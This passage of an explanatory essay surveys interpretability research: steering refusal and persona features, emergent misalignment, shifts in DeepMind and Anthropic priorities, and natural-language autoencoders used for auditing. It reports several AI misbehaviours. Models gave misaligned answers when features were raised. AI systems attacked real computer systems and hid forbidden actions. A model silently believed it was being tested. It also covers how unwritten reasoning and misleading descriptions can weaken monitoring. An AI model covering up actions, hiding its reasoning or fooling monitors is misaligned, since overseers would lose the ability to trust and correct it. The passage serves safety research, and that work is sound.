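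The model went from about 62 right answers to 120, with nine questions still wrong. The feature evidently accounts for most of the effect, but the nine errors must have some other cause, possibly the intervention itself. This is an impressive scientific result, but an engineer trying to remove a dangerous behaviour could not accept a remedy that failed 7% of the time, or 700 times in every 10,000 uses.

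The experiment also shows that control over a mechanism can be used for harm. The model had been withholding correct answers from people who implied they would misuse them, so the change that restored its accuracy also made it more helpful to those people. A developer with the same knowledge could strengthen the refusal feature instead.

A remedy for one model may not work in another. A direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only in the network it came from, so engineers can't simply copy it into a model with a different design. They can repeat the search, as Vetter and colleagues did in four open models, where they found features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas in jailbreak prompts. Raising a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and lowering one brought misaligned models almost back to their original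 rates of such answers. This is good evidence that the method carries over, but engineers have to repeat the search for each new model. Wang and colleagues add that extensive further training could change even the same model so much that researchers would need different tools.

Researchers may also have the wrong explanation, or only one of several that fit, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether bad training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent, rather than just moving the assistant towards a villain. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while preserving the differences between its characters. If the assistant still became harmful, the damage could not be necessary for that change. The answer would matter to an engineer because lowering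 a villain feature might make a damaged model more polite without making it more consistent.

### Useful explanations without complete ones

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, once hoped to avoid such gaps by explaining whole networks. Two leading teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. In a companion post, the team argues that researchers can have a significant effect without near-complete understanding. The toxic persona feature supports this view, since Wang and colleagues could adjust it without knowing how the rest of GPT-4o worked.

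Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

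The amount of material is itself a problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. In one experiment, researchers averaged a model's activity over each whole message before looking for features. In one conversation they tested, an assistant gave 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features for individual tokens concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature for the whole message concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A model that had to pick the right message from ten succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

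Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has been easier than explaining all of it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The team trained the copies together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

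Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in everyday use, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. One reason for caution is that the training method rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activity, whether or not the description is true. Two copies of the same model could in principle succeed with descriptions that mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings by other means, including changing the prompt to see how the model responded.
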